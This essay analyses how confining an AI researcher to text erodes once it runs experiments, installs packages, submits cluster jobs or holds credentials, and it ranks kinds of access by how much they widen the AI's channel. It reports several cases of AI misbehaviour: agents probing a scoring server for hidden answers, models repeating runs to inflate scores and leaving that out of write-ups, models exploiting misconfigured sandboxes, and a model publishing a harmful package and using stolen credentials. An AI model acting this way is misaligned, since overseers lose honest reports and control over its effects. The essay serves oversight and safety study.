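# How text-only confinement of AI researchers erodes when they run experiments and use computing clusters

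## Confining an AI researcher to text

Output-only confinement is a proposal for using a powerful AI safely by letting it affect the world only through text, which people read before they act on it. Research seems to suit this arrangement, since it ends in a paper, a proof or a program, which a colleague can check before using. Research on AI fits less well, because AI researchers spend much of their time running code, training models and managing large groups of computers. An AI doing their job needs to be able to do these things too, which lets it act without a person checking first.

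The idea of confining an AI to text is older than the systems it now applies to. Philosophers and computer scientists discussed it for years as "oracle AI", which LessWrong's *Oracle AI*, a wiki entry on a web forum about AI risk, credits to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. An oracle is an AI built to answer questions, with no other means of acting. An agent, by contrast, is an AI that takes actions in sequence, such as running commands on a computer, and sees the results as it goes.

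### Why answering seemed safer than acting

The proposal is a response to the concern that an AI far more capable than people might have goals its makers didn't intend. An agent with such goals would carry out its own plans, whereas an oracle would have to give its plan to a person, who could question or reject it. In a message to an early mailing list, Bostrom also argued that a wise user could ask questions whose answers made later steps safer, while an unwise user who might ask dangerous questions would presumably otherwise have built an unsafe, world-transforming AI directly. Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom later reviewed possible control methods in *Thinking inside the box* (2012) and concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would still be potentially dangerous.

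Part of the danger comes from how a system finds its answers. In his 2008 essay *Dreams of Friendliness*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, disputed an assumption often made by people who proposed oracles, that a system which only answers questions would need no goals. To answer a hard question well, a system has to work out what to learn, how to reason and which of many possible responses to give. That takes a powerful search aimed at some target, and Yudkowsky thought such a search would be frightening if it had the wrong target, even if it only produced answers.

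The question people would most like to ask an oracle is how to write the code of an AI that always does the right thing. He also pointed out that an oracle that could answer this correctly would already have to contain a solution to alignment, the problem of making an AI's goals and behaviour match what people intend, so asking it doesn't avoid the problem.

Text-only confinement also depends on the person reading the text, who may be persuaded to let the AI out. "Human beings are not secure systems", Yudkowsky wrote, and he and Justin Corwin tried to show it with a role-playing game. According to LessWrong's *AI Boxing (Containment)*, the game runs over text chat, with one person playing an AI in a box and the other a gatekeeper who can let it out. Yudkowsky played the AI five times, against people who had approached him and who had to listen for at least two hours. Corwin played it 26 times,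 against people he had approached himself, with no time limit. Both persuaded the gatekeeper in many of their games, but not all. The evidence is thin because there were few gatekeepers, they knew they were playing a game, and Yudkowsky's transcripts remain private, so others can't check what worked. Still, many gatekeepers gave in to a persuader with only human abilities, even though all they had to do was keep refusing.

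An AI's answers can do harm even when it isn't trying to persuade anyone. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that people use an oracle's answers to decide how to act, and that a forecast can change the odds of the event it predicts. For example, a published prediction that a bank will fail can lead depositors to withdraw their money, which can cause the failure.

### Two oracle designs from 2017

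Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, tried to remove the AI's incentive to manipulate its readers. They assumed that the box holds, so the AI can affect the world only through its answers. They also assumed that the AI is arbitrarily intelligent and maximises a reward, that escaping would bring it the highest reward, and that at least one of its possible answers would eventually lead to its release. Under these assumptions, an ordinary oracle would give that answer. They chose such pessimistic assumptions because a design that works in the hardest case should also work in easier ones.

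"Reward" here means the numerical score a system receives in reinforcement learning, a training method in which the system tries things and adjusts towards whatever scores higher.

Armstrong and O'Rourke's counterfactual oracle chooses its answer as if nobody will ever read it. Suppose the question is about a quantity that can be measured later, such as a company's share price in three months. After the oracle answers, a random mechanism determines whether anyone will read the answer. Nearly always, the oracle shuts down at once with a reward of zero, and people read the answer only after that. On rare occasions, called erasures, nobody ever reads it. Instead, an automated system waits until the true value is known and gives the oracle a reward that depends on how close its answer was.

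The reward is R = I × S(F, o), where I is 1 after an erasure and 0 otherwise. S is a proper scoring rule, meaning that its expected value is highest when the answer o equals the true expectation of F. A common choice is the negative squared error, −(F − o)². Since the reward is always zero without an erasure, the best answer depends only on the erased cases. It is E(F | erasure), the expected value of F if nobody sees the forecast. A message crafted to trick its reader gets no reward, because the oracle is already off and its reward is zero by the time anyone could be fooled.

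The experiment used a small neural network and 26 imaginary companies. If nobody saw the forecast, the first company made a profit of 25, the second 24, and so on down to zero. If investors and customers saw it, they reacted, and the profit became 70% of what it would have been plus 60% of the forecast. A company on course for a profit of 6, with a published forecast of 6, ended up with 7.8. The network learned only from rounds in which the forecast was erased, and its error in those rounds fell to zero. Its error on published forecasts persisted because it was predicting what profits would be if nobody saw the forecast.

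The safety requires accepting that inaccuracy. On the same figures, an oracle rewarded for accurate published forecasts would do best to announce 10.5, because announcing it would make it true. For warnings, the counterfactual answer is better anyway. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) observes that someone who asks about future risks wants a prediction that fails because people acted on it.

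The design has narrow uses, though. The question has to be exact enough for a machine to score the answer, and that machine has to resist manipulation. "Will this medical treatment work?" qualifies only if someone tests the treatment after the answer is erased. People also must not ask a second oracle the same question after the first answer is erased, because the first oracle might anticipate this and describe a world in which people read the second oracle's answer.

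The method is poorly suited to research. It works well enough for forecasting how a planned experiment will turn out, but not for proposing new experiments. Nobody can score an erased proposal without carrying it out, and confinement should prevent an AI's proposals from being carried out unread.

People do read the low-bandwidth oracle's answer, but it can choose only from a list of answers that they wrote beforehand and believe to be harmless. At the extreme, the list is just "yes" and "no". To allow more general answers, the operators can estimate the length of the shortest message that could do harm and permit only shorter ones. The oracle's reward must depend on the current answer alone. If later answers counted too, the oracle could send a series of individually harmless messages that together form a dangerous one.

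Armstrong and O'Rourke use a five-bit limit, which allows 32 different answers, to illustrate the problem. A question with 1,024 possible answers needs ten bits, so the operators might ask one oracle for the first five and another for the rest. This is safe if they can verify the first oracle's half, reward that oracle and terminate it before they start the second. If they can only judge the two halves together, each oracle can deliver half of a message that gets both of them released.

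Operators can also use this design in research by giving the oracle a list of projects and asking which is most likely to succeed. They fund its choice and another project picked at random from the list, then base the reward on how much better the oracle's choice did, even if that judgment is subjective. Because people act on the answer, the oracle could still make an unlikely outcome likely by naming it. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions whose best answer stays the same whether or not anyone hears it.

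A research paper runs to tens of thousands of characters, too many to declare harmless on length alone, and nobody can draw up a list of permitted papers without having done the research. One could restrict the AI to proving theorems that people have already stated and check each proof with a simple program, so that very little could slip through. But in a young field much of the work is finding out which theorems are worth proving, and an AI that may suggest them has a wide channel again. A company that wants new ideas from its AI therefore gives up these guarantees and can rely only on the person who reads the paper.

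### Alignment research as the first job

OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022), by Jan Leike, John Schulman and Jeffrey Wu, argued for relying on a human reviewer. The three knew of no solution to alignment that would keep working as AI grew more capable, and thought one would be very hard to find. They proposed the more modest goal of building a system that does alignment research faster and better than people can. It would take over more and more of the work, while human researchers shifted from writing research to reviewing it. The proposal's main premise was that judging alignment research is substantially easier than producing it, especially with AI help.

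They had in mind a setting fairly close to an oracle's. The AI would not need unrestricted internet access, since many of the tasks take the form of language or code, and language models did not by default pursue goals of their own in the world. They conceded that the least capable model able to help might already be too dangerous to use without proper alignment. In that case, the scheme would yield little.

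The idea became a programme in July 2023, when OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* announced a new team under Leike and Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, with a four-year deadline and 20% of the computing power the company had secured to date. The team was to build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher" and then use vast amounts of computing power to scale up its work. During training, other AI systems would help judge tasks too hard for people to judge unaided. Automated searches would check the finished model for bad behaviour and its internal workings for signs of trouble. Finally, the team would deliberately train misaligned models to test whether its methods caught them.

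Leike gave more detail in an interview with Daniel Filan, *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023). Part of the attraction was that a company can get more AI researchers by buying more chips. The gain is large only if the AI does nearly everything, and Leike spoke of automating 99% or 99.9% of the tasks. If people do the remaining 1%, the same staff can in principle produce a hundred times as much research. Leike also thought OpenAI could train such a system in a safer but less efficient way, because an in-house researcher, unlike a chatbot, doesn't have to compete in a market.

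Many of the tasks Leike described were small and self-contained. For example, an oracle could read a new paper and suggest what to do next, which takes a few thousand tokens (fragments of words) and no long-term aims. But his list also included implementing machine-learning experiments, running them and looking at the results. An oracle can write the code and look at the results, but a person has to run the experiments, so the plan included work beyond text from the start.

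He also told Filan he expected that people would be unable to read all the output and give detailed feedback once the equivalent of millions of AI researchers were at work. He therefore wanted to measure how well a model could lie coherently, and whether it could break through security to copy its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or talk an engineer into copying them.

Filan raised a version of Yudkowsky's old objection with Leike, asking what would be left for a trustworthy alignment researcher to solve if building one already takes a good deal of alignment. Leike answered that the first such system would work out how to align its own next version, rather than starting on superintelligence, and that version would do the same for the one after. This approach requires less of the first system, but every step depends on someone, or some trusted tool, recognising bad work.

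Critics doubted that premise early on. One reply to *A minimal viable product for alignment*, a post in which Leike had argued for the same approach, held that selecting for strategies that look promising to a reviewer also selects for strategies that fool the reviewer. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has since warned that the mistakes left in automated research will mostly be the ones human reviewers are least likely to catch. *Can we safely automate alignment research* is more hopeful about some of the work, arguing that certain types of alignment research are easier to evaluate than others. That seems right. A program can check a formal proof line by line, and a programmer can read and test a short piece of code, but there is no comparable test for an argument that a new training method will stay safe in a much more capable model.

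The team lasted less than a year. Lawfare reported that Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, Leike in protest, and that OpenAI disbanded the team. Fortune (2024) reported that the company had never given the team the computing power it promised.

OpenAI's 2023 goal of building an automated alignment researcher survived in a different form. In September 2026 the company announced that, by its own metrics, it had a model that could serve as an "automated research intern", carrying out well-defined tasks under human direction. Its next target, according to Fortune (2026), is an automated AI researcher by March 2028 that could set its own research questions and conduct experiments with less human supervision. OpenAI wrote in 2026 that an automated AI researcher "can also be" an alignment researcher, and added that people still set its research priorities and decide whether to scale, pause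 or deploy systems.

### Three conditions

An AI researcher works under output-only confinement if all of the following hold:

1. Text is the only route by which the AI's choices affect anything outside it.
2. A person reads the text before it has effects.
3. Nothing the AI does persists elsewhere, whether as a stored file, a running program, a changed setting or a copy of the AI.

Treating text as an AI's only route to the outside world is an idealisation, even when its machine is in a sealed room. Yudkowsky pointed out that a working computer moves electrons and spins disks, which has tiny physical effects beyond its case. An AI's channel is every route, intended or not, by which its choices can affect anything outside it, and it is useful to ask how wide that channel is.

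Reading an AI's output first protects people only if the reader understands it well enough to refuse it. Someone who approves a thousand-line program without following it has technically met the condition but gained very little protection. The ban on persistence addresses the danger in the five-bit example, where individually harmless pieces combine into something harmful. An AI that can leave pieces behind can combine them later, after a reader has approved each one.

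A paper or a proof can satisfy all three conditions, and so can code that has not been run. Running code is an action, and its effects depend on where the code runs and what it can access. Developers often run an agent's code in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to contain a program's effects. Large training runs need a cluster, a large group of linked computers on which developers train and test models. To use a cluster, an agent needs a credential, which is a password, key or token that lets a person or program use a system. The agent can also use that credential to run commands that nobody has read.

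## Why AI research needs experiments

A company could refuse to give its AI researcher a credential and accept slower work. How much slower the work would be depends on which parts of the job require access to a computer.

### One turn of the research cycle

In *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, breaks the work of a leading AI company's staff into more than sixty tasks. The list is modeled on O\*NET, a database that does the same for about 1,000 US occupations. It groups the tasks into six phases: decide, design, build, run, analyze and communicate. OpenAI used these phases in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) to sort the work its researchers hand to coding agents.

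Suppose a team suspects that a model would get better at mathematics if it trained on fewer but harder problems. In the decide phase, someone has to judge whether the idea is worth the computing time. An AI can help with this using only text, by reading the record of earlier work and recommending a next step. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tested this skill for *When AI builds itself*. It found 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken an unhelpful detour, showed various models only the work up to that point, and asked each what it would do next. A separate model, which could see how the session had ended, rated Claude Mythos Preview's suggestion above the researcher's actual choice 64% of the time. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, it rated the models' suggestions higher only about 20% of the time.

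Designing the experiment also takes only text. The team has to settle which problems count as hard, how many models to train and what to compare them with. Building it means writing the code and assembling the data, which is harder with text alone. An AI can write a program without running it, but long programs seldom work the first time, and programmers find many of their mistakes by running the code. A confined AI would have to hand over untested code and wait for someone to send back the error message.

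The run phase can't be done in text. Epoch AI divides it into monitoring training runs and fixing them when something goes wrong, keeping clusters working, and keeping finished models available to users. All of these tasks require acting on live machines, often quickly. Anthropic describes a case in which a routine upgrade began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude a little text about the problem and access to the cluster. Claude worked through the running jobs, testing one setting at a time, until it traced the crashes to an obscure debugging flag and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, and Anthropic thinks it would normally have taken two to three days.

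Agents are fairly good at this phase, so keeping them out of it means losing useful work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports more recent figures from OpenAI. Agents succeeded on 79% of training-run checks and completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference (running a finished model).

Analysis can be done in text again if someone brings the AI the results, and so can communication, the last phase. In principle, then, a text-only AI can take on four of the six phases and part of a fifth. But researchers mostly want help with the rest. OpenAI found that research and infrastructure code dominated its agents' output in January 2026. By August, every kind of work had grown, especially technical help and monitoring runs, but high-level planning was still a minimal fraction of the output.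 Plans are short, so their share of the output understates their importance.

The phases also depend on each other, because each pass through the cycle raises a question that researchers can answer only with another run. The team with the hard maths problems, for example, may find that its model got worse, look at the training logs, suspect that the problems were too hard too early, and want another run with the easy ones first.

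Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, came close to testing a text-only researcher. The model under test designs experiments and interprets the results, while a separate coding agent, the same for every model, writes and runs the code and reports back. The test has eight open-ended research tasks, and each attempt ends after 40 hours of computing on an H100, a data-centre chip, or 120 hours of elapsed time. At least two human experts attempted each task, and Sherburn used the best attempt as the baseline. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, used experimental computing 2.3 times as efficiently as that baseline, though the margin of error runs from 1.15 to 4.37.

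An AI can do the thinking behind experiments very well without running them itself. It still needs them to be run, and in *TasteVal* another AI with access to a computer ran them. To keep all the AIs confined to text, a company would have to replace that coding agent with a person.

### People as the AI's hands

In a short dialogue posted on a web forum, someone asks a confined superintelligent AI to explain in text how to make a perfect battery. The AI answers that it can't work everything out from a poor copy of Wikipedia, and asks for equipment to act on the world. The person refuses, but offers to run any experiments it needs. The AI sends a long list of specifications, which the person checks carefully, finds safe and carries out. The AI then sends another list, and after a few rounds of this the world ends.

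The dialogue doesn't explain how this would happen, so it is hardly evidence that it would. It does describe a real weakness, also present in Armstrong and O'Rourke's five-bit example, which is that a person can approve every step and still miss their combined effect. Someone who carries out an AI's experiments also becomes part of its channel, even if they work slowly and carefully.

People who want a good battery will offer to run experiments for the AI whether or not it is scheming. One reader objected that an AI whose only goal is to produce the best message it can within a week has no reason to seek more power, so it would send a poor answer rather than request equipment. That seems right about the AI's motives, but a poor answer leaves the user with a bad battery.

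In AI research, a person who runs experiments for a text-only AI mostly pastes its code into a computer and pastes the output back. Many programmers worked roughly this way with early chatbots. At Anthropic, the amount of code each engineer added began to climb in 2025, when Claude started to run code itself instead of suggesting it for an engineer to copy. The models were also improving at the time, so the change in access can't account for all of the increase.

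### What waiting costs

A simple model gives a sense of the delay. Suppose a project needs n experiments, each of which depends on the result of the one before. Each takes r hours to run and another h hours of human handling, in which someone reads the request, approves it, starts the run and returns the result. The total time is

T = n(r + h).

A project of 50 one-hour experiments, run one after another, takes 50 hours if nobody has to handle the requests. If each request waits until someone deals with it on the next working day, the handling time h might be 8 hours, and the project takes 50 × 9 = 450 hours. If each experiment instead runs for 120 hours, or five days, the project takes 6,400 hours with handling and 6,000 without, a difference of about 7%.

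However many experiments there are, human handling multiplies the total time by 1 + h/r, where h is the time a person spends on each experiment and r is the time the machine takes to run it. Human review therefore adds proportionally the most time to short, frequent runs and very little to long ones. This is convenient in one respect, because approval delays the largest training runs least, and those are presumably the ones a company would most want a person to approve.

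A company can reduce h by keeping a reviewer on hand. If the reviewer needs fifteen minutes per request, the 50 one-hour experiments take 62.5 hours. But the reviewer must be available day and night and spends 12.5 hours on one agent's requests, and companies now run a great many agents at once.

The AI could also ask for several experiments at a time. If the 50 experiments don't depend on each other and there are enough machines, it can order them in five batches of ten, and the project takes 45 hours even with eight hours of handling per batch. But experiments often do depend on each other, and ordering those in batches saves waiting time only by using more computing power, which is scarce. Suppose every experiment has two possible results, and each result calls for a different next experiment. To order three rounds in advance, the AI must ask for seven experiments, only three of which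 will be useful. Ten rounds require 1,023 experiments, only ten of which will be useful.

Long runs can lose more time than the 7% suggests, because the model leaves out any need for a person to intervene after a run has started. Runs do fail, which is why people monitor them. If a five-day run stops ten times and waits eight hours for a person each time, that adds 80 hours. An AI allowed only to restart failed runs would save most of that time, but it would be acting on a cluster without a person reading its commands first.

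### Agents that ran their own experiments

The best evidence of what agents can do with short experiments comes from an Anthropic study, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, in which Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 an open problem in alignment and let them work on it with very little direction. The study is close to what Jan Leike, one of the colleagues, had described when he was on OpenAI's superalignment team.

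The problem is weak-to-strong supervision: how to train a strong model when the only teacher is a weaker one. The weak model stands in for people, who may one day have to supervise AIs more capable than they are. There is a natural floor, the weak teacher's own performance W, and a natural ceiling, the performance C that the strong model reaches when it trains on correct answers. If a method brings the strong model to P, the share of the gap it has recovered is

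(P − W) / (C − W).

A score of 0 means the strong model did no better than its teacher, and a score of 1 means the teacher's weakness did not reduce the strong model's performance.

Each agent had its own sandbox, where it could write code and train models. The agents shared findings on a forum and sent their predictions to a scoring server that held the correct answers outside the sandboxes. The two models in the experiment were small, so each training run took less than two hours.

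The main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people would prefer. Two of the human researchers spent seven days tuning four known methods and recovered 23% of the gap. The agents recovered 97% within five days, working a combined 800 hours at a cost of about $18,000 in computing and model use.

The comparison somewhat favors the agents. Two people can't work 800 hours in seven days, and these two were adjusting earlier methods rather than looking for new ones. The agents could also submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, which let them tune their methods to the test. Some worked out correct answers by changing a single prediction, resubmitting the set and checking whether the score rose. On a coding task that required them to predict whether programs were correct, agents ran the programs to get the answers. None of the researchers had foreseen these tricks. Anthropic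 says it detected and disqualified the entries.

The agents' methods didn't always work as well outside the original task. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a plainer account of the study, reports results on two kinds of problem that the agents hadn't worked on with these methods. The best method recovered 94% of the gap in mathematics and 47% in coding. The second best recovered 75% in mathematics and made coding results worse. When the researchers tried one of the methods on Claude Sonnet 4, with the systems Anthropic uses to train its products, the gain was half a point, too small to distinguish from chance. Anthropic calls this the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues describe one that had recovered 78% on the original task, so the 97% method may not have been tested on Sonnet 4. They also suspect that they applied the method they did test poorly.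 Still, nobody has shown that the agents' success on small models carries over to large ones.

The failures during development are more relevant to confinement than the headline figure. In early trials, Wen and colleagues had Claude write a large pool of specific research ideas in advance for the agents to carry out. Such a pool is more or less what a text-only researcher would deliver. Progress was much worse this way. Many ideas that sounded principled did not work, and the agents spent computing time on them that they would otherwise have redirected at the first bad sign.

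Agents also did worse when they had to follow a fixed sequence of steps, from proposal through plan and code to full training, than when they had no set sequence. Agents that were free to choose ran quick, small experiments to test an assumption, and trained in full only if it held. They could also read the training logs, see that a run had failed for some incidental reason, fix the problem and try again. With only a score, they would have had reason to drop the idea. The researchers didn't confirm these findings at full scale, but they saw the same pattern in many trials.

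The delay model gives a rough estimate of how much human handling would have slowed these agents. They worked for about 89 hours each on average, enough for about 44 consecutive two-hour runs. Eight hours of handling per run would have stretched that work from under four days to about eighteen. That delay is tolerable for a single study, but much less so for a company that routinely runs such studies.

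The effect is stronger in shorter experiments. With each model release, Anthropic gives the new model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. The new model rewrites the code, runs it, times it and repeats the process. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

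Anthropic warns against reading the 52-fold figure as a speed-up of real training, since it depends on how inefficient the starting code is. Comparing the models with each other and with the person is more informative. That comparison relies on repeatedly changing code and timing it. A text-only AI couldn't do this, because nobody can tell exactly how fast a program will run on a given chip by reading it.

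Even a single measurement can take many runs. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* covers a contest to train a small image-recognition model in the least time, in which each solution ran 200 times to get a reliable score. Two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, made most of their gains by shortening the training schedule. The baseline used 10.5 passes through the data, and all their attempts settled between 9 and 9.75. Finding a number like that takes trial and error. Anthropic's Fable also contributed new ideas, which take more than trial and error to develop but need just as much testing.

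### When access to the machines wasn't enough

These tests had clear scores and quick feedback. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports on a harder one, Epoch AI's InnovationEval. It tests whether an agent can carry out a whole research project and discover a training technique as good as one that people recently published.

The human-made technique was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Epoch chose two models that had never seen the SDPO paper, Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Each got a sandbox without internet access and 3,000 hours on graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that train AI models), worth thousands of dollars. They had to invent a technique that beat a strong existing one.

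Neither technique came close to matching SDPO. Fable 5's brought no improvement. On a generous reading, Sol's achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, apparently by reusing methods Sol had already learned. But it also slowed training, and the figure fell to 15% when Owen and Bye compared scores after similar amounts of time and excluded gains from outside the task's rules.

Both models also made their results look better than they were. When they stopped making progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the best. Training involves chance, so the same method scores slightly differently from run to run. If the variation follows a bell curve, the best of ten runs will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations above the method's mean score. The models' transcripts show that they knew this would inflate their scores. Fable 5's write-up mentioned the repeats only in passing, and Sol's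 left them out.

Newer models did better but still fell short. The SDPO paper was probably in the training data of GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, and both showed signs of remembering it. Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding the method without citing its source. Fable 5.1 tried SDPO, gave up after several bad results and claimed a different change as its main novelty, though this change added little to its score. Fable 5 failed to match the paper even when given its text. Owen and Bye conclude that carrying out ideas is still a bottleneck, as well as having them. They tested only one technique, and they add that recent models do far better than models from a year ago would have.

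InnovationEval weakens the case for a company deciding today whether to give AI researchers access to machines, since its agents had plenty of access and achieved little. The benefit on open-ended projects is smaller than the speed-up test suggests. But the result doesn't support text-only confinement, because models that struggle to make a known method work when they can test it would hardly do better if they couldn't. A reader who had only the write-ups could also easily have believed them. Owen and Bye found the repeated runs because they had the transcripts and checked each result.

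### Why proofs are different

A mathematical proof written in a formal language such as Lean is a good text-only product because a simple program can check it. The reader doesn't have to trust whoever wrote it or even follow the argument, but they still have to read the statement of the theorem to make sure it means what they think it means.

A proof is equally valid whether an AI finds it on the first attempt or after a thousand failures. In experiments, however, the number of attempts affects how strong the evidence is. A high score from one planned run is evidence for a method, but the same score picked from a thousand runs may be luck, and a reader can't tell which it is from the score alone. To check, the reader has to run the experiment again, which can take as much computing as the original.

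An AI working on a proof can get the feedback it needs from the checker. The checker can run on the same isolated machine, needs no cluster or outside data, and can reject one attempt after another without a person in between. In the delay model, h is close to zero for everything except the finished proof. Running the checker already goes slightly beyond pure text, because the AI is running a program, but it gives the AI very little power to act.

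Some AI research falls in between. The faster training code in Anthropic's test took many trials to find, but the finished program is text, and a person can check it by running and timing it. A company could accept such a program from an AI that ran all its trials in a closed sandbox, because a person can measure the program's whole benefit in a short time.

The recent speedup in discovery is not limited to proofs. *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), an August note by the evaluation group METR, compares published discoveries across fields. By then, mathematical results were appearing somewhat faster than before, while optimizations, meaning improvements to existing solutions, showed no dramatic change. Discoveries of security flaws, which people usually confirm by running an attack, rose most sharply. The note covers only public discoveries, and AI companies may well keep their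 own optimizations private.

Whether a model gets better at mathematics by training on fewer, harder problems depends on the model and the problems, so someone has to train it to find out. Other parts of AI research consist of theorems, such as proofs that one algorithm needs fewer steps than another or that a training procedure settles on an answer under stated assumptions.

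## What each kind of access adds to the channel

An AI that trains models itself needs access to computers, which a company can grant one permission at a time. The company can let the AI run code but not install software, or train models but not use the internet. Each permission widens the channel, some much more than others.

### How much can pass

One way to compare channels is to count the bits each can carry. One bit is enough to choose between two possibilities, and a choice among N possible messages carries at most log₂ N bits.

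- One answer from a list of 1,000 carries about 10 bits, since log₂ 1,000 ≈ 9.97. The low-bandwidth oracle works at this scale.
- A report of 2,700 tokens, or roughly 2,000 English words, carries at most about 45,000 bits if the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens. Each token carries up to log₂ 100,000 ≈ 16.6 bits, and 2,700 × 16.6 ≈ 45,000.
- A trained model of a billion 16-bit numbers holds up to 16 billion bits.

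The model could hold as much information as about 350,000 of the reports. At eight minutes each, one person would need more than twenty years of full-time work to read that many. Nobody can read a model's weights the way they read a report, either.

These figures are upper bounds because they count every message the format allows and treat them all as equally likely. Nearly every random string of 2,700 tokens is gibberish, which a reader would throw away. If about eight tokens would make sense at each point, each token carries three bits instead of 16.6, and the whole report carries about 8,100 bits. Some of those bits encode facts the AI didn't choose, such as the results of the experiment.

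The figure for the model is probably an even larger overestimate. An AI that trains a model picks only a program, some settings and perhaps some data, and the training process computes the weights. If people fix the data and the random numbers in advance and the AI writes only a 2,700-token program, there can't be more possible models than possible programs. The AI's choices then account for at most 45,000 bits of the finished model, however large it is. The bound rises if the AI also writes the training data, but it reaches 16 billion bits only if the AI can choose each number in the model file.

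Small messages can also add up. In the weak-to-strong study, the scoring server returned only a score, but agents that queried it often enough could work out hidden answers. Wen and colleagues found that a cap on submissions stopped this only when it was very tight, at around ten over hundreds of hours of work. Under any practical cap, the agents budgeted their submissions more carefully and returned to the same tricks. Here the information flowed towards the AI, but information sent out of the sandbox through a narrow channel would add up in the same way.

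### Effects that come before the reading

The number of bits in a message doesn't show how soon it takes effect. A 45,000-bit report has no effect until someone reads it and acts on it, but a command to cancel every job on a cluster may fit on one line, and the machines carry it out immediately.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a test of hacking skills in which Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful software package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. Claude mistook the real registry for part of a simulation. The package stayed up for about an hour before the registry's security systems removed it, and by then 15 real systems had downloaded and run it. One belonged to a security company, and Claude used credentials from it to get further into the company's systems.

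Anthropic learned of this only when it reviewed the records of 141,006 test runs. A competent person reading the package before it went out might well have prevented the incident. A size limit probably would not have, because harmful code can be shorter than a research report.

Limiting connection speed does help protect very large files. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which assesses Claude Mythos Preview, lists limits on how fast data can leave sensitive systems among the company's defences. The weights of its models take up several terabytes, so a slow connection makes stealing them take longer and easier to notice. At ten million bits per second, for example, copying out one terabyte takes about nine days, while copying out the billion-number model would take under half an hour.

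### Nine kinds of access

The table below lists nine kinds of access, roughly in order of how far their effects can reach. The last column shows which of the three conditions of output-only confinement fail for each kind, using the short names "text only", "read first" and "no persistence".

| Access | What can now leave | Who sees it first | Can people undo it? | What fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
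| Text that a person copies out | Reports, proposals, code nobody has run | The person copying it | Yes, until someone acts on it | Nothing, if the reader understands it |
| Code in a sandbox | Results, plus anything the sandbox fails to contain | Nobody; the computer runs it | Usually, by deleting the sandbox | Text only and read first, within the sandbox |
| Installing packages | Requests to a package server | Nobody; the server answers | Mostly, by rebuilding the sandbox | Text only, read first |
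| Shared storage | Files that others can open | Whichever person or program opens the file next | Only if nothing has used the file yet | All three |
| Submitting jobs to a cluster | Programs on many machines, and the models they train | Nobody; a scheduling program starts the job | People can cancel the job but not recover the computing time | All three |
| Credentials for monitoring and repair | Changes to other people's runs | Nobody; the live system changes | Partly, by restarting from the last saved state | All three |
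| Internet access | Anything the AI can send | The recipient, often a machine | Often not | All three |
| Starting other agents | Instructions and permissions | The new agent | Only if someone can trace every agent and what it did | All three |
| Changing shared code or training data | Changes to everyone's later work | A reviewer, if the company requires one | Code yes; models already trained with it, only by retraining | No persistence, and read first if there is no review |

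The ranking is rough. A job on a well-isolated cluster may be safer than one in a badly built sandbox, and a company that reviews every change to shared code may control those changes better than it controls its agents' everyday experiments.

### Running code and installing packages

An AI that runs code in a sandbox can find its own mistakes, but people no longer read the code before it runs, so they rely on the sandbox to confine whatever the code does.

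Sandboxes at Anthropic have a fairly good but imperfect record. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that, in evaluations run inside its own sandbox tools, the company found no case of Claude breaking through the boundary to reach outside resources. It did find that some sandboxes were misconfigured and that models had used the errors, though without compromising any outside system. Anthropic had already acknowledged in its April risk update that such errors might let a model as capable as Mythos Preview escape.

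If nobody reads the code beforehand, the record of what it did becomes more important, and the AI shouldn't be able to alter that record. Wen and colleagues kept the important logs of their nine agents outside the sandboxes to protect them from accidental deletion, but this would also help against deliberate deletion.

Letting an agent install packages is a small convenience that makes its work much harder to check by reading. Most research code relies on other people's libraries, which the agent would otherwise have to rebuild or wait for someone to supply. But a single install line may bring in thousands of lines of outside code, and a person who reads every word the AI wrote sees only the library's name. Each request to the package server is also a small channel out of the sandbox, and a server that several agents use can become a link between them.

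### Shared storage and training jobs

Agents that work on the same problem do better if they can learn from each other's results. Wen and colleagues' agents posted findings to a forum and uploaded copies of their code to a common store. The researchers tried three ways of sharing the findings: a database that agents searched by keyword, a search tool that ran on a remote machine, and a full copy of the findings placed in each agent's sandbox. The full copy worked best, because agents could find results by browsing that they wouldn't have known to look for.

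The most useful arrangement here also linked the agents most widely. One agent's text reached every other sandbox, where it could affect the next experiment before any person read it. Someone could delete a bad file later, but other agents might already have built on it.

A sandbox with a graphics processor is enough for experiments on small models. Larger experiments need a cluster, and an AI that runs them by itself needs permission to submit jobs. Anthropic has had Claude autonomously train models to improve their scores on public tests for failures such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear).

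Unlike a command in a sandbox, a cluster job is meant to keep running after the agent has moved on to something else. It can occupy many machines for days, and it produces a trained model, which people can test but can't check by reading, as they could a report. If they cancel the job halfway, they lose the computing time it has used, which on a large run may be worth far more than the AI's own work.

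### What cluster access bought

At Anthropic, Claude took about two hours to trace crashes across tens of thousands of training jobs, work that usually takes two to three days. That speed shows why companies go further and let an AI monitor and repair runs.

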